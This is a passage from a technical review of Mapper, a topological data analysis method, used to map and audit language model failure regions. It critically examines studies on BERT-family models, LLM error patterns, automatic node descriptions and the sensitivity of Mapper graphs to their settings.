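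The choice of embedding can change the map a great deal. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues fine-tuned several models (trained them further on a specific task) to label 4,282 words, mostly prepositions, by their meaning in a sentence. The word "from" can mark a person who gave something or a place where something started. In the graph from BERT-Tiny, a very small model, both uses share a component. In RoBERTa's graph they form two components, while in DeBERTa's the place uses are separate but the giver uses are grouped with "my", "their" and "your". The map can also change when the same model is fine-tuned differently. After BERT-base learned a coarser set of labels for the same words, "my" appeared in two components, where before it had been spread over many. Anyone auditing a closed model should therefore build maps from at least two embeddings and check that the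 failure region appears in each.

Most of the work on language models avoids these difficulties by using BERT, which Google released in 2018, and related models. These models turn a text into embeddings and, after fine-tuning, can assign it a label. They don't generate text, researchers can inspect their activations, and the same input always gives the same output.

### Disputed tweets

Rair and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 relative of BERT, on the majority labels of tweets about COVID-19, the 2020 US election and racial justice, then tested it on 3,057 other tweets. The model agreed with the majority on 95.4% of the tweets where all five annotators agreed, 82.2% of those with a four-to-one split, and 61.5% of those with a three-to-two split. Always answering "not offensive" would have scored 54.9% on the 856 tweets in this last group.

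Rair and colleagues built a separate graph for each level of agreement and each of their six filters, always with 40 intervals and 30% overlap. They clustered with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to the local density of points, and allowed clusters as small as two tweets. They measured the purity of each connected component, the share of its tweets that carry its most common label, counting a tweet twice if it appears in two nodes. They measured purity once with the human majority labels and once with the model's predictions, and called a component pure if it reached 90%. The table gives averages over the six filters, and the last column also gives the standard deviation across them.

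| Annotators' split | Components pure by prediction | Components pure by human label | Components where the two majorities match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99.5% | 81.8% | 97.1% ± 3.9 |
| 4 to 1 | 98.0% | 54.8% | 94.1% ± 12.0 |
| 3 to 2 | 98.0% | 31.5% | 77.7% ± 20.5 |

Rair and colleagues conclude that the model gives one answer to a whole neighbourhood of tweets, even where people disagree, and they think this helps explain why it is overconfident. One of their examples is a tweet accusing the governor of Florida of trying to kill people. Three of the five annotators found it offensive, but the model was 96.4% confident that it was not.

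Some of this purity is expected, because the embedding comes from the model's final layer and the model makes its prediction from that same embedding. Tweets with nearly identical embeddings will almost always get the same prediction, so a cluster of them will be nearly pure. Other clustering methods would probably give similar results on these embeddings, but Rair and colleagues did not try any without Mapper.

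Many small components would also reach 90% purity by chance, because two tweets drawn at random from the disputed group have the same human label about half the time. The human labels are a partial control for this, since they belong to the same tweets in the same components. Only 31.5% of those components were pure by human label, so small size alone can't explain the 98%. The control is partial because the model may have given one of the two answers much more often than the annotators did, in which case its predictions would agree by chance more often.

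The results for other models are better evidence that the purity is not automatic. On the disputed tweets, only 59.2% of BERT-Base's components and 62.8% of DistilBERT's were pure by prediction. Both models are about as accurate on these tweets as RoBERTa-Large (60.7% and 60.6%), and both also predict from the final embedding. Across the five smaller models, the purity figures on disputed tweets range from 59.2% to 88.4%, although Rair and colleagues describe near-perfect purity by prediction as common to all the models they tried. The figures are possibly lower because a component can be a long chain of nodes. If the chain crosses from one class to the other, every node in it may be uniform while the component is mixed. Purity figures for single nodes would show whether this happened.

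The 77.7% match also seems to describe only the minority of components with a clear human majority. Rair and colleagues define it over all components, but in an appendix they describe it as a match among these "pure" components, and the reported percentages fit the appendix. With the L2 norm as the filter, 15.4% of components were pure by human label and the match was 50%. The smallest counts that give these percentages are two pure components out of thirteen, one of which matched. For one of the random projections, 26.3% and 60% fit five pure components out of nineteen, three of which matched. Much of the spread across filters, from 50% to 100%, could come from these small counts.

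Rair and colleagues chose their resolution and overlap by looking at graphs. With fewer than 30 intervals, distinct regions merged, and with more than 50 the graph broke into fragments. An overlap of 10% or 20% also caused fragments, while more than 50% filled the graph with redundant nodes and edges. The pictures they publish of these checks all use the unanimous tweets and one random projection, and they come without purity figures. Those figures would have been useful, because smaller fragments are more likely to be pure. (In the preposition graphs of Yan and colleagues, three labels shared a component at 20 intervals and were almost fully separate at 80.)

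The evidence on filters is better. Under every filter, 94.7% to 100% of components on the disputed tweets were pure by prediction, while 15.4% to 42.5% were pure by human label. The gap appears even under the two random projections, so it doesn't depend on a carefully chosen filter. It also appears when Rair and colleagues use two-dimensional filters, with 20 intervals in each direction and 20% overlap.

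However, the filter strongly affects which tweets appear on the map. HDBSCAN discarded 26.6% of the disputed tweets as noise when the filter followed the direction separating the two classes, and 26.0% when it was the first principal component, but only 3.8% when it was eccentricity. Rair and colleagues suggest that tweets near the boundary between the classes are the most likely to be discarded. If they are right, the map omits the tweets that would most often make a component impure, which an auditor would particularly want to see.

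### Predicting errors from node purity

An auditor would like to know from the graph where a model is likely to go wrong on new inputs. Rathore, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *TopoBERT*, tested this on BERT-base while they were fine-tuning it to label prepositions by meaning. They used the L2 norm as the filter, with 50 intervals and 50% overlap, and built the graphs from the training words. Their measure of purity applies to single nodes:

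purity = 1 − H(labels in the node) / H(evenly spread labels)

H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero if all labels are the same and largest if they are spread evenly. A node with a single label therefore has purity 1, and a node with an even mixture has purity 0.

During fine-tuning, the average purity of the nodes rose with the model's accuracy on held-out words. The correlation was highest, at 0.93, in the ninth of the model's twelve layers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost anything that improves during training will correlate with accuracy.

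In their second test, Rathore and colleagues predicted whether the model would label individual held-out words correctly. For each held-out word, they found the nearest training word and looked up the purity of that word's node. They predicted success if the purity was above a threshold set on separate data. The model labelled nearly 80% of the held-out words correctly, so always predicting success would be right that often. The purity rule's predictions of success were right more often than that throughout fine-tuning, though the rule missed some of the words that the model got right.

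This is a real forecast, because it doesn't use the held-out word's own label. But always predicting success is about the weakest possible baseline. The model's confidence, which is already available, might do just as well. So might the mix of labels among the nearest 10 or 20 training words, which requires no graph. Rathore and colleagues tried neither, so it is unclear whether Mapper contributed anything beyond a list of neighbours.

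The graph was more clearly useful for showing which labels the model confused. Partway through fine-tuning, one chain of mixed nodes contained sentences labelled cost, possession and theme. These sentences were about money, which suggests that the model was grouping them by subject and not, as it should have, by the preposition's function.

### Recovering known failure patterns

Stringham and colleagues applied Mapper to the errors of models that write text. They wanted learnable descriptions of failures, such as "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". They used school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, so they didn't need a judge to mark the answers.

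They counted a curriculum standard or exam subject as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, then tested whether methods without access to these labels could rediscover the patterns.

Their Mapper method has these steps.

1. Build a graph from embeddings of the questions, with the L2 norm as the filter, 100 intervals and 50% overlap.
2. Mark every node that contains at least one wrong answer, and give it an error score, which is its coverage (its share of all the model's errors) times its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones).
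3. Merge two marked nodes if an edge joins them and the merged node has a higher error score. Repeat until no merger raises the score.
4. Take the merged regions with the highest scores, as many as there are known patterns.
5. Give GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions in each region and ask it for one description of what they have in common.

For example, suppose a model makes 100 errors and one node has 10 wrong and 10 right answers. Its coverage is 0.10 and its error ratio is 1, so its score is 0.10. A neighbouring node has 10 wrong and 20 right answers, so its score is 0.05. Ignoring the few questions they share, the two nodes together have 20 wrong and 30 right answers, which gives a score of 0.20 × 0.67 = 0.13, so they merge. If the neighbour had only 2 wrong answers and 20 right ones, the merged score would be 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.05, and the nodes would stay separate.

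This rule favours large regions. For a region with w wrong and c right answers, the score is proportional to w²/c. Adding a small neighbour raises the score whenever the neighbour's error ratio, w/c, is more than half the region's, so a region can grow to include parts of the map where the model does considerably better. If the model's errors were spread evenly, merging would continue until regions covered whole components. The size of a merged region is therefore no evidence that errors are concentrated there. The rule also needs an exception for nodes with no right answers, since their error ratio is infinite.

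To score the methods, Stringham and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rate how well each generated description matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Recall is the best rating any description received for each known pattern, averaged over the patterns. For one method, they also compared o3-mini's ratings with a human judge's, and the average difference was 0.05 points.

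The simplest competing method was direct prompting, in which GPT-4o receives all the wrongly answered questions at once and lists the patterns, with no embedding or graph. In the last two columns, the methods also had the reasoning that the audited model wrote before each answer.

| Audited model and questions | Known patterns | Direct | Mapper | Direct, with reasoning | Mapper, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
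| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 4.53 | 4.40 | 3.80 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 3.09 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.00 | 3.86 | 3.43 |

Without the reasoning, direct prompting averages 3.68 over the six rows and Mapper averages 3.25. Mapper does better than the other two methods in the comparison. D5, which prompts a model to contrast wrong and right answers, averages 3.0, and IntegrAI, a 2023 method that clusters embeddings without a graph, averages 2.9.

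Mapper beat direct prompting in two of the six rows, but neither win is reliable. On MMLU mathematics the margin was 0.06, while ratings varied by about 0.12 between runs of o3-mini. All five mathematics subjects also counted as failure patterns, so a method could score well by naming the questions' topics without finding where the errors were concentrated. For Claude 3 Sonnet the margin was 0.76, but direct prompting scored higher once the methods had the model's reasoning. On MMLU health, Mapper's descriptions scored between "no match" and "weak match".

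These scores give little information about how stable the graphs are, because the variation that Stringham and colleagues report comes from running o3-mini three times on the same descriptions. They did not rebuild the graphs with other settings or another embedding, and they don't name the model that produced the embeddings. A different embedding model might change the ranking of the methods.

Recall also doesn't rise when a method finds a real failure pattern that cuts across the curriculum standards, although finding such patterns is a main reason for using Mapper. Descriptions of failures that don't exist don't lower it either. Stringham and colleagues leave open why prompting did better than the embedding-based methods. Perhaps embeddings group questions by topic and wording, while errors depend more on the operations a question requires.

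Their paper also has a user study, in which twenty people judged whether a language model would fail on a set of MMLU questions, before and after learning a list of its strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of them improved. The user study did not use Mapper, and the list came from the 2023 study that introduced IntegrAI. Still, the results suggest how a description can mislead, whichever method produced it. Participants learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology, and their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios then fell from 64% to 12%. Stringham and colleagues suspect that people mistook the moral scenarios for sociology.

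The newest text-generating models in the table are the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024, and there is no Mapper score for GPT-4o. Neither Stringham and colleagues nor the studies of models related to BERT mapped the errors of a 2026 model. The results may not apply to newer models, because better models make fewer errors to cluster, and GPT-4o had only one failure pattern on MathCAMPS.

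### Describing nodes automatically

Someone still has to work out what the inputs in a region have in common, and a graph can have hundreds of nodes. Yan and colleagues built Explainable Mapper, which uses GPT-4o to do part of this work. When the user picks a node, GPT-4o receives the node's words and the sentences they appear in, then writes a summary of at most 50 words and three keywords. It can also compare two nodes or describe how the use of a word changes along a path.

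A second step checks how stable the description is. GPT-4o writes five variants of each sentence, rephrasing it or changing one word while keeping the word under study. The program keeps a variant only if the word's new embedding is close enough to the others in the node. GPT-4o then describes the node again from the altered sentences, and the program measures how similar the two descriptions are. A consistency score of 1 means they are practically the same.

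Yan and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't make a description correct. The same model writes both descriptions from nearly the same sentences, so it can easily make the same mistake twice. A vague description also tends to score well, because it fits almost any set of sentences.

Six researchers tried the tool on embeddings from BERT-base. One compared two components that contained the word "resources". GPT-4o described the first as about "abundance or lack" and the second as about "scarcity". These descriptions hardly differ, yet the consistency score was 0.92, which the researcher found misleading. He had thought that the first component was about island countries and the second about mainland countries, but on rereading the sentences he found islands in the second one too.

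Across the study, the researchers used GPT-4o's descriptions 26 times and accepted 19 of them. Yan and colleagues' details of each case show that the researchers accepted four of seven descriptions when they had already formed a specific idea of their own, and 15 of 19 when they had only a general idea or none. These numbers are small, but they fit the worry that people accept a plausible description more readily when they have nothing to compare it with. In an audit, it would be sensible to have someone read a sample of the inputs and write down a guess before seeing the automatic description.

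Yan and colleagues tested the tool on BERT, some of its relatives and ModernBERT, a model of the same type from late 2024. They leave models such as GPT and Llama to future work. Those models compute each word's embedding only from the words before it, so changes later in the sentence would not affect the embedding, and the check would need different variants.

### Comparing two representations

Auditors often want to know what changed between two versions of a model. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) compares two Mapper graphs of the same inputs. It adds an edge between a node in one graph and a node in the other whenever they share an input, then runs a clustering algorithm on the combined graph to find pairs of matching regions. A region may match one region in the other graph, split into several, merge with others or have no counterpart.

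One test compared BERT-base after two and after six passes through the training data, again on the preposition task. After two passes, one region mixed two uses of "like", as in "it seems like it's healthier" and "I felt like I was in heaven", and the model labelled 64.5% of the words there correctly. After six passes, the two uses had separated and the model labelled all of the words correctly. Another test compared BERT-base with BERT-Tiny. BERT-Tiny was 58% accurate in its worst region, which mixed three meanings of "like", while BERT-base was 100% accurate in the matching region.

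These comparisons show where a model improved, which a single accuracy figure for each version can't do. But the accuracies seem to cover words the models had trained on, so the 100% may reflect memorization, and accuracy could be lower on new sentences. Yan and colleagues also picked these regions as illustrations and don't give the accuracy for all of them.

They applied the same method to CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in a common space, using 5,000 photographs with one caption each. The image graph placed pictures of a woman with a fire hydrant among other pictures of women, while the caption graph placed the same examples among fire hydrants. An auditor mapping CLIP's errors could therefore find a failure region for women using the images, or one for hydrants using the captions, even if the errors were the same.

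The matching depends on further choices by the analyst. With the default settings, comparing BERT-base after two and six passes gave 78 pairs of regions. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the edges within the earlier graph, seven of those pairs became one. They treat the pairs as starting points for exploration and don't claim that any one matching is the best. A count of regions that split or merged between two versions of a model therefore means little without the weights used to produce it.

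## How much does the graph change when the filter, cover or clustering changes?

Every map described so far depends on the choice of filter, cover and clustering. Madukpe and colleagues list sensitivity to these settings as one of Mapper's main limitations and warn that even slight changes can produce a very different graph. The nine-input example is small enough to show how such a change affects an audit. Its original graph was a path of five nodes, with the two failure regions, {0,1} and {7,8}, at opposite ends.

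### The nine inputs under other settings

Suppose first that the cover divides the scale from 0 to 1 into equal thirds that don't overlap. The lowest third contains only inputs 0 and 8, the highest only input 4, and the middle third contains the rest, which form the clusters {1,2,3} and {5,6,7}. No input belongs to two clusters, so the graph is five unconnected nodes. The failing nodes are now {0} and {8}. An auditor would take them for isolated failures and miss the errors at 1 and 7, which are in nodes with an error rate of 1/3, below the average of 4/9.

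The graph also depends on where the thirds begin. If they divide the observed range, 0.10 to 0.90, the graph again has five unconnected nodes, but these are now {0,1}, {2}, {3,4,5}, {6} and {7,8}. Every error is again in a failing node.

If we restore the original cover and raise the linking distance from 1 to 2, the middle interval forms a single cluster, {1,2,3,5,6,7}, because inputs 3 and 5 are exactly 2 apart. The graph then has four nodes in the shape of a Y, with this cluster at the centre and {0,1}, {7,8} and {3,4,5} as the arms. Both failure regions still appear, with the right inputs in them. But both connect to the same cluster, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that one kind of borderline input shades into both kinds of failure. Inputs 1 to 3 and inputs 5 to 7 actually lie on opposite sides of the input the model handles best.

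At a linking distance of 6, inputs 1 and 7 also link. The lowest interval becomes one cluster, {0,1,7,8}, in which the model gets all four inputs wrong, and the graph is a path of three nodes. An auditor would report one failure region and look for one cause, although the inputs in it come from opposite ends of the line. Clustering no longer splits any interval, so the graph is no more informative than a histogram of the probabilities.

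The last change is to use position instead of probability as the filter. The linking distance goes back to 1, and the intervals [0, 3.2], [2.4, 5.6] and [4.8, 8] cover the line, again overlapping by 25%. The result is a path of three nodes, {0,1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,7,8}, with error rates of 2/4, 0/3 and 2/4. One half is barely above the overall error rate of 4/9, so an auditor would conclude that the model is mediocre towards both ends but not consistently bad anywhere, when it gets all of 0, 1, 7 and 8 wrong. A finer cover largely corrects this. Five intervals of length 2, with the same overlap, give end nodes {0,1,2} and {6,7,8}, each with an error rate of 2/3.

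| Setting changed | Nodes | Pieces | Failure regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | {0,1} and {7,8} |
| Equal thirds of 0 to 1, no overlap | 5 | 5 | {0} and {8} |
| Linking distance 2 | 4 | 1 | {0,1} and {7,8} |
| Linking distance 6 | 3 | 1 | {0,1,7,8} |
| Position as filter, three intervals | 3 | 1 | None well above average |

The cycle rank is 0 in all five graphs. Someone who tracked only loops would call this example perfectly stable.

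### What an analyst could engineer

*Any Graph is a Mapper Graph* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2024) proves that some choice of filter and cover will turn a data set into any given graph, provided the data set has at least as many points as the graph has edges and isolated nodes combined. The construction needs no real clustering. It lays out one region for each desired node, overlaps two regions wherever the graph should have an edge, and defines a filter that sends at least one data point into each overlap. Such a filter is unrelated to what the points are, and the paper calls one version "admittedly quite contrived".

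*The Inverse Mapper Problem for Two-Dimensional Data* (Belton and Schnider, 2026) studies a case where the analyst has far less freedom. The data are points in a plane, the filter is height, and only neighbouring intervals overlap. If the points are in general position, the analyst can still choose the cover and clusters to produce any tree (a connected graph without loops) that has no more nodes than there are points. But edges only join clusters from neighbouring intervals, so every loop has an even number of nodes and triangles can't occur.

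The proof uses a cover that nobody would choose in practice, with two intervals that each contain all the data. Its clusters have to resemble those of single linkage only in that the links holding different clusters together must not cross. Real single linkage with a fixed threshold is much more restricted. For the nine inputs with their original filter and cover, it can produce only four graphs: 13 nodes in nine pieces, one for each input, at distances below 1; the five-node path from 1 up to 2; the Y from 2 up to 6; and the three-node path from 6 upwards. These theorems are a good reason to distrust a graph whose settings somebody tuned until it looked right, but they give little idea of how much a graph changes in ordinary use.

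### Loops on a rolled sheet

Sen and colleagues measured this on data whose true shape they knew. They scattered 2,500 points over a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll and cut a rectangular hole in it, leaving about 2,100 points. They also used 1,000 points from a noisy circle and 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each described by 64 numbers. When the filter is height along the roll's axis, the sheet's Reeb graph has one loop, which goes around the hole, so the correct cycle rank is 1. The table gives the cycle rank they found at each resolution for ordinary Mapper and for fuzzy Mapper, a variant with a softer cover.

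| Resolution | Ordinary Mapper | Fuzzy Mapper |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 26 | 11 |
| 28 | 28 | 6 |
| 32 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | 18 | 2 |

Sen and colleagues call the jump between resolutions 12 and 24 a "topological explosion" and say that the graph turns from a summary into a mesh. The drop in the number of points per interval is probably a major cause. Ignoring overlap, an interval contains about 350 points at resolution 6 and only about 50 at resolution 40. Each interval covers a thin strip of the sheet, and where a strip has few points, chance gaps break it into several clusters. Neighbouring strips break in different places, so the edges run around the gaps and form loops unrelated to the real hole.

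The count drops from 28 loops to 18 because a loop needs an unbroken ring of clusters, and as the strips get even sparser, rings that should not exist also break up. The drop doesn't mean the graph has become more accurate. In another of their runs on the sheet, Sen and colleagues found 11 loops at resolution 25, while the table has 26 at resolution 24. One extra interval is unlikely to explain that difference, so the two runs must have differed in some other setting or in the points themselves.

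Changing the cover can also hide a real loop. In *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms*, Belchí, Brodzki and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 noisy points from two concentric circles and varied the number of intervals from 2 to 22 and the overlap from 2.5% to 50%. With an odd number of intervals, the inner circle first appeared as a loop at between 7 and 13 intervals, depending on the overlap. With an even number, it first appeared at about 14, so adding a single interval could make the loop disappear.

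The likely reason is where the intervals fall. An odd number puts one interval across the centre of the circles, so the inner circle can become a ring of four nodes, as the upright circle did under three bands. An even number puts a boundary at the centre. If one interval covers the top half of the inner circle and the next covers the bottom, the circle becomes two nodes joined by one edge, which is not a loop. A boundary can split a small failure region in the same way, and the analyst has no reason to prefer 12 intervals to 11.

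### Filters, linking distances and the silhouette score

To test the filter, Sen and colleagues built graphs of the rolled sheet with three different ones and compared them by silhouette score, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. If a is a point's average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster, its score is

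(b − a) / max(a, b).

A clustering's score is the average over all points, on a scale from −1 to 1. For ordinary Mapper, it was −0.049 with height as the filter, −0.063 with the first principal component and −0.117 with the first coordinate. For fuzzy Mapper, the three scores were between −0.043 and −0.060.

We can learn very little from these numbers about what the filter did to the graph. The score requires every point to belong to exactly one cluster, so Sen and colleagues first assigned each point to the node with the nearest centre. That step discards the shared points, and with them the edges. The sheet is also continuous, so a good graph has to divide it into pieces that touch. A point near a boundary is then about as close to the next cluster as to its own, so a correct graph should score near zero. Dividing the sheet into small, compact pieces can raise the score while destroying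 the connections between them.

Sen and colleagues recognize these problems and treat the score only as a diagnostic. Their own search over a range of covers shows why, since the fuzzy Mapper graph with the best silhouette score, which used ten intervals, broke the sheet into disconnected pieces. They don't give the cycle rank or component count for each of the three filters, so their work doesn't measure how much the filter changes the graph itself.

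The silhouette score is just as uninformative about the linking distance. Sen and colleagues clustered with DBSCAN and varied this distance, the radius within which points count as neighbours, from 0.1 to 0.7. For ordinary Mapper on the sheet, the score stayed between about 0.009 and 0.018. On the noisy circle, it peaked at 0.326 near the smallest radius and then stayed at about 0.238.

Belchí and colleagues varied the same radius but looked at the graphs, using two concentric circles with 5,000 points, 17 intervals and 35% overlap. Between 0.06 and 0.09, stray fragments disappeared and both circles remained clear. Above 0.1, the inner circle began to lose detail. The graph lost the inner circle at about 0.32, and the two circles started to merge at about 0.45. If the inner circle represented inputs on which a model fails and the outer circle inputs on which it succeeds, a radius of 0.5 would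 mix the two in the same nodes, and the graph could show no separate failure region.

### Ball Mapper, fuzzy Mapper and ensemble Mapper

Several variants of Mapper aim to reduce the number of settings or soften their effect. Sen and colleagues compared three of them with the ordinary algorithm. In one test they kept the settings fixed and drew 50 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) from the rolled sheet. This tests sampling stability, or how little the graph changes when the data change, whereas the experiments above tested parameter stability by changing only the settings. The coefficient of variation of the cycle rank (its standard deviation divided by its mean) was 14.9% for ordinary Mapper, 8.8% for Ball Mapper and 37.1% for fuzzy Mapper.

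Ball Mapper, introduced in *Ball mapper* (Dłotko, 2019), has no filter or clustering step. It puts a ball of fixed radius around the first point that no ball covers yet, and repeats this until every point is covered. Each ball is a node, and an edge joins two balls that share a data point. Applied to the nine inputs in order, with a radius of 1, it gives the original five-node path, since the balls around 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 contain the same inputs as the original nodes. But if input 1 comes first in the file, there are only four balls, {0,1,2}, {2,3,4}, {4,5,6} and {6,7,8}, and the error rate at each end falls from 2/2 to 2/3. The graph therefore depends on the order of the data, even though order is not an explicit parameter. For this reason, *Mapper-type algorithms for complex data and relations* (2021) recommends computing the graph for several orderings as well as for a range of parameters.

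On the rolled sheet, Ball Mapper's low variation is misleading. Its cycle rank was between 339 and 482 across the radii and noise levels that Sen and colleagues tried, but the correct value is 1, or 2 if the loop formed by the roll itself is counted. The balls overlap across the surface, and every small ring of balls adds loops to the graph, which Sen and colleagues call the "lattice effect". One graph with a cycle rank of 482 had about 8.1 edges per node, which implies roughly 68 balls and 550 edges. These loops reappear in every sample because they come from packing balls onto a surface.

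They also point out that Ball Mapper's cycle rank stayed at about 455 as the resolution changed, but this is true by construction because Ball Mapper has no resolution parameter. It has a radius instead, and on the noisy circle the cycle rank was 63 at a radius of 0.1, the correct 1 at 0.2, and 16 at 0.35. On the digit images, Ball Mapper produced one piece with 11,054 loops, while ordinary Mapper produced 12 pieces with one loop in total. Depending on the method, an auditor could conclude that the same images form a single connected mass or a dozen separate groups.

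Fuzzy Mapper, as Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) define it in *GK-Mapper*, replaces the fixed intervals with fuzzy clusters of filter values. Each point has a degree of membership in every fuzzy cluster, and its degrees add up to 1. The algorithm assigns a point to every fuzzy cluster in which its degree reaches a chosen threshold, then continues as usual. If the threshold is above one half, no point can be assigned to two fuzzy clusters, so the graph has no edges.

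At resolution 40, fuzzy Mapper's graph of the sheet had 2 loops and ordinary Mapper's had 18, but fuzzy Mapper removed loops by cutting the sheet up. The sheet is in one piece, while fuzzy Mapper's graphs had 20.6 pieces on average and 39 at resolution 28. Ordinary Mapper's graphs averaged 2.3 pieces. On the noisy circle, fuzzy Mapper sometimes lost the one real loop at high resolution. For an audit, having fewer loops is probably not worth these errors, because a single failure region spread over several pieces would look like several unrelated problems.

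The 37.1% coefficient of variation also makes fuzzy Mapper look less stable than it was. Its cycle rank averaged 3.6 over the bootstrap samples, so the standard deviation was only about 1.3 loops. For Ball Mapper, 8.8% of 339 to 482 loops is a standard deviation of about 30 to 42. Ball Mapper's loop count therefore varied far more and was further from the correct number. The coefficient of variation divides by the mean, so the same spread looks smaller for a method that finds more loops. That makes it a strange way to compare methods when the correct number is 1.

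Ensemble Mapper, which Kang and Lim (2021) proposed in *Ensemble mapper*, builds many graphs with different numbers of intervals and different overlaps and combines them. In the version that Sen and colleagues ran, the program keeps the ten graphs with the best silhouette scores and merges similar nodes from them into the nodes of one final graph. Ordinary Mapper broke the rolled sheet into nine pieces at the highest resolution, while the ensemble kept it in one piece. (Sen and colleagues describe this as constant, but the component count had a standard deviation of 0.43 across resolutions, so there must have been some exception.)

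The ensemble did worse on loops, finding about 27 on the sheet where there should be 1. Sen and colleagues put this down to the merging step, which gives a thick mesh instead of a clean outline. On the noisy circle, the ensemble was less stable than ordinary Mapper. Its cycle rank went above 40, with a standard deviation of 15.74, while ordinary Mapper's stayed the same at every resolution. On the digit images, the standard deviation of the component count was almost the same for the ensemble (1.66) as for a single graph (1.71). The ensemble also uses the silhouette score to decide which graphs to keep, but a high score on the sheet could mean that a graph had broken the sheet into pieces.

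### Unstable and stably wrong graphs

Sen and colleagues distinguish two ways a graph can mislead. An unstable graph changes unpredictably when the settings or the data change a little, as ordinary Mapper's graph of the sheet did at high resolution. A stably wrong graph has the same false features every time, such as Ball Mapper's hundreds of loops or the ensemble's 27.

Ordinary Mapper can also produce a stable graph that is wrong. Sen and colleagues scored its stability on the sheet over a grid of settings, and 12 intervals with 70% overlap scored best. The graph they drew with those settings, using the first coordinate as the filter, preserved neither the sheet's loops nor its general shape.

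An analyst who looks for stability can therefore end up further from the truth. With the nine inputs, the five-node path, which follows the Reeb graph's two branches, appears only for linking distances from 1 up to 2. The Y appears from 2 up to 6, and the longest range, every distance from 6 upwards, gives the graph with a single failure region. An auditor who tried distances of 6, 7, 8 and 9 would get the same graph each time and might wrongly report, with some confidence, that all four errors belong together.

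Repeating the analysis can expose an unstable graph, because the results will disagree, but detecting a graph that is consistently wrong takes some knowledge from outside it. Sen and colleagues knew there was a hole because they had cut it themselves. An auditor rarely knows the true shape of a model's embeddings, but can read the inputs in a failure region and check whether they have anything in common. In the same way, looking at the positions of 0, 1, 7 and 8 is enough to see that they form two groups.

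### Which changes matter to an audit

Most of these experiments count loops, but an auditor seldom needs that number. In the five-node path, adding an edge between {1,2,3} and {5,6,7} raises the cycle rank from 0 to 1 but leaves the two failure regions unchanged. Adding an edge between {0,1} and {7,8} instead also raises the cycle rank to 1, but it merges the two failure regions into one, which would change what the auditor reports.

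Splits and mergers matter because each failure region may need a separate explanation. If two regions merge, an engineer may look for a single cause and stop after fixing one of the two. If a region splits, its parts may each be too small to attract attention, or people may fix the same fault several times. Mixing failures with successes can also hide a region. In the graph with position as its filter, nothing merged or split, but the failures shared their nodes with so many successes that both regions' failure rates fell to about the average.

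The component count is somewhat more useful than the cycle rank, because a failure region can't extend across two components, but it is still a crude guide. Removing the overlap from the nine-input cover raised the component count from one to five without changing the number of failure regions, and raising the linking distance to 6 halved the number of failure regions without changing the component count. Sen and colleagues used no model errors in their experiments, so we can't tell from their figures how often real failure regions split or merge.

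The inputs in a region can also change while all the counts stay the same. Loughrey, Orr and colleagues (2020), in *Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs*, give an example using gene measurements from 1,027 women with breast cancer, where the outcome of interest was survival instead of error. They built a graph by hand, using the standard deviation of each patient's measurements as the filter. It contained a group of three patients who had all survived, although all three had the basal subtype, which usually has a poor outlook.

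They then rebuilt the graph with randomly generated filters, 1,000 from each of three families, and had a program search each graph for groups with unusually high survival. The groups they report, one from each family, had 51, 21 and 49 patients, and at least 98% of each group had survived. None of these groups included the original three patients. In the group of 21, no patient had the basal subtype and 20 had oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours, while the original three all had receptor-negative tumours. A doctor would draw quite different conclusions from the two graphs, even though both have a small region of high survival.

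Part of this contrast comes from the search. The program only accepted groups of at least ten patients, so it could not have returned the original three on their own, although a larger group could have included them. Loughrey and colleagues also chose among thousands of graphs by looking for this kind of region, and they name overfitting as a problem for later work. An auditor who tries filters by hand until a failure region appears is selecting graphs in the same way.

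A useful check on parameter stability would therefore compare the inputs themselves. For two graphs of the same data, the auditor can ask what share of the inputs in one graph's failure regions also falls in the other's, and whether inputs that shared a region still do. Both questions are needed, because a change can pass one test and fail the other. Removing the overlap from the nine-input cover keeps only two of the four failing inputs in failure regions. A linking distance of 6 keeps all four, which passes the first test, but puts inputs 0 and 8 together, which fails the second. Rair and colleagues tried six filters and several covers on their tweets, but they checked only the purity of components and the appearance of the graphs, which would not reveal such a change.

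This comparison requires a fixed rule for what counts as a region, since otherwise its boundary can move arbitrarily between graphs. Loughrey and colleagues require that a region's nodes be connected, that their average outcomes lie within a set tolerance of one another, that the region differ from the neighbouring nodes by a set amount, and that it be large enough not to be an outlier but smaller than its surroundings. When they set the minimum size too low on an artificial graph, the program returned many tiny regions, so an auditor should vary that threshold along with the filter, the cover and the linking distance.

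## What do the stability theorems guarantee when the cover or the sample changes?

Rebuilding a Mapper graph under other settings tests only those settings, whereas a theorem can apply to every cover of a certain kind, or to every large enough sample from a population. The main theorems about Mapper use a distance to compare its graph with the Reeb graph of the same filter.

### Persistence diagrams and bottleneck distance

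In a Reeb graph drawn with the filter value as height, every connected piece has a trunk that runs from its lowest value to its highest. It may also have loops and side branches that point up or down. A persistence diagram represents each of these features by a point whose two coordinates are the filter values at which the feature begins and ends.

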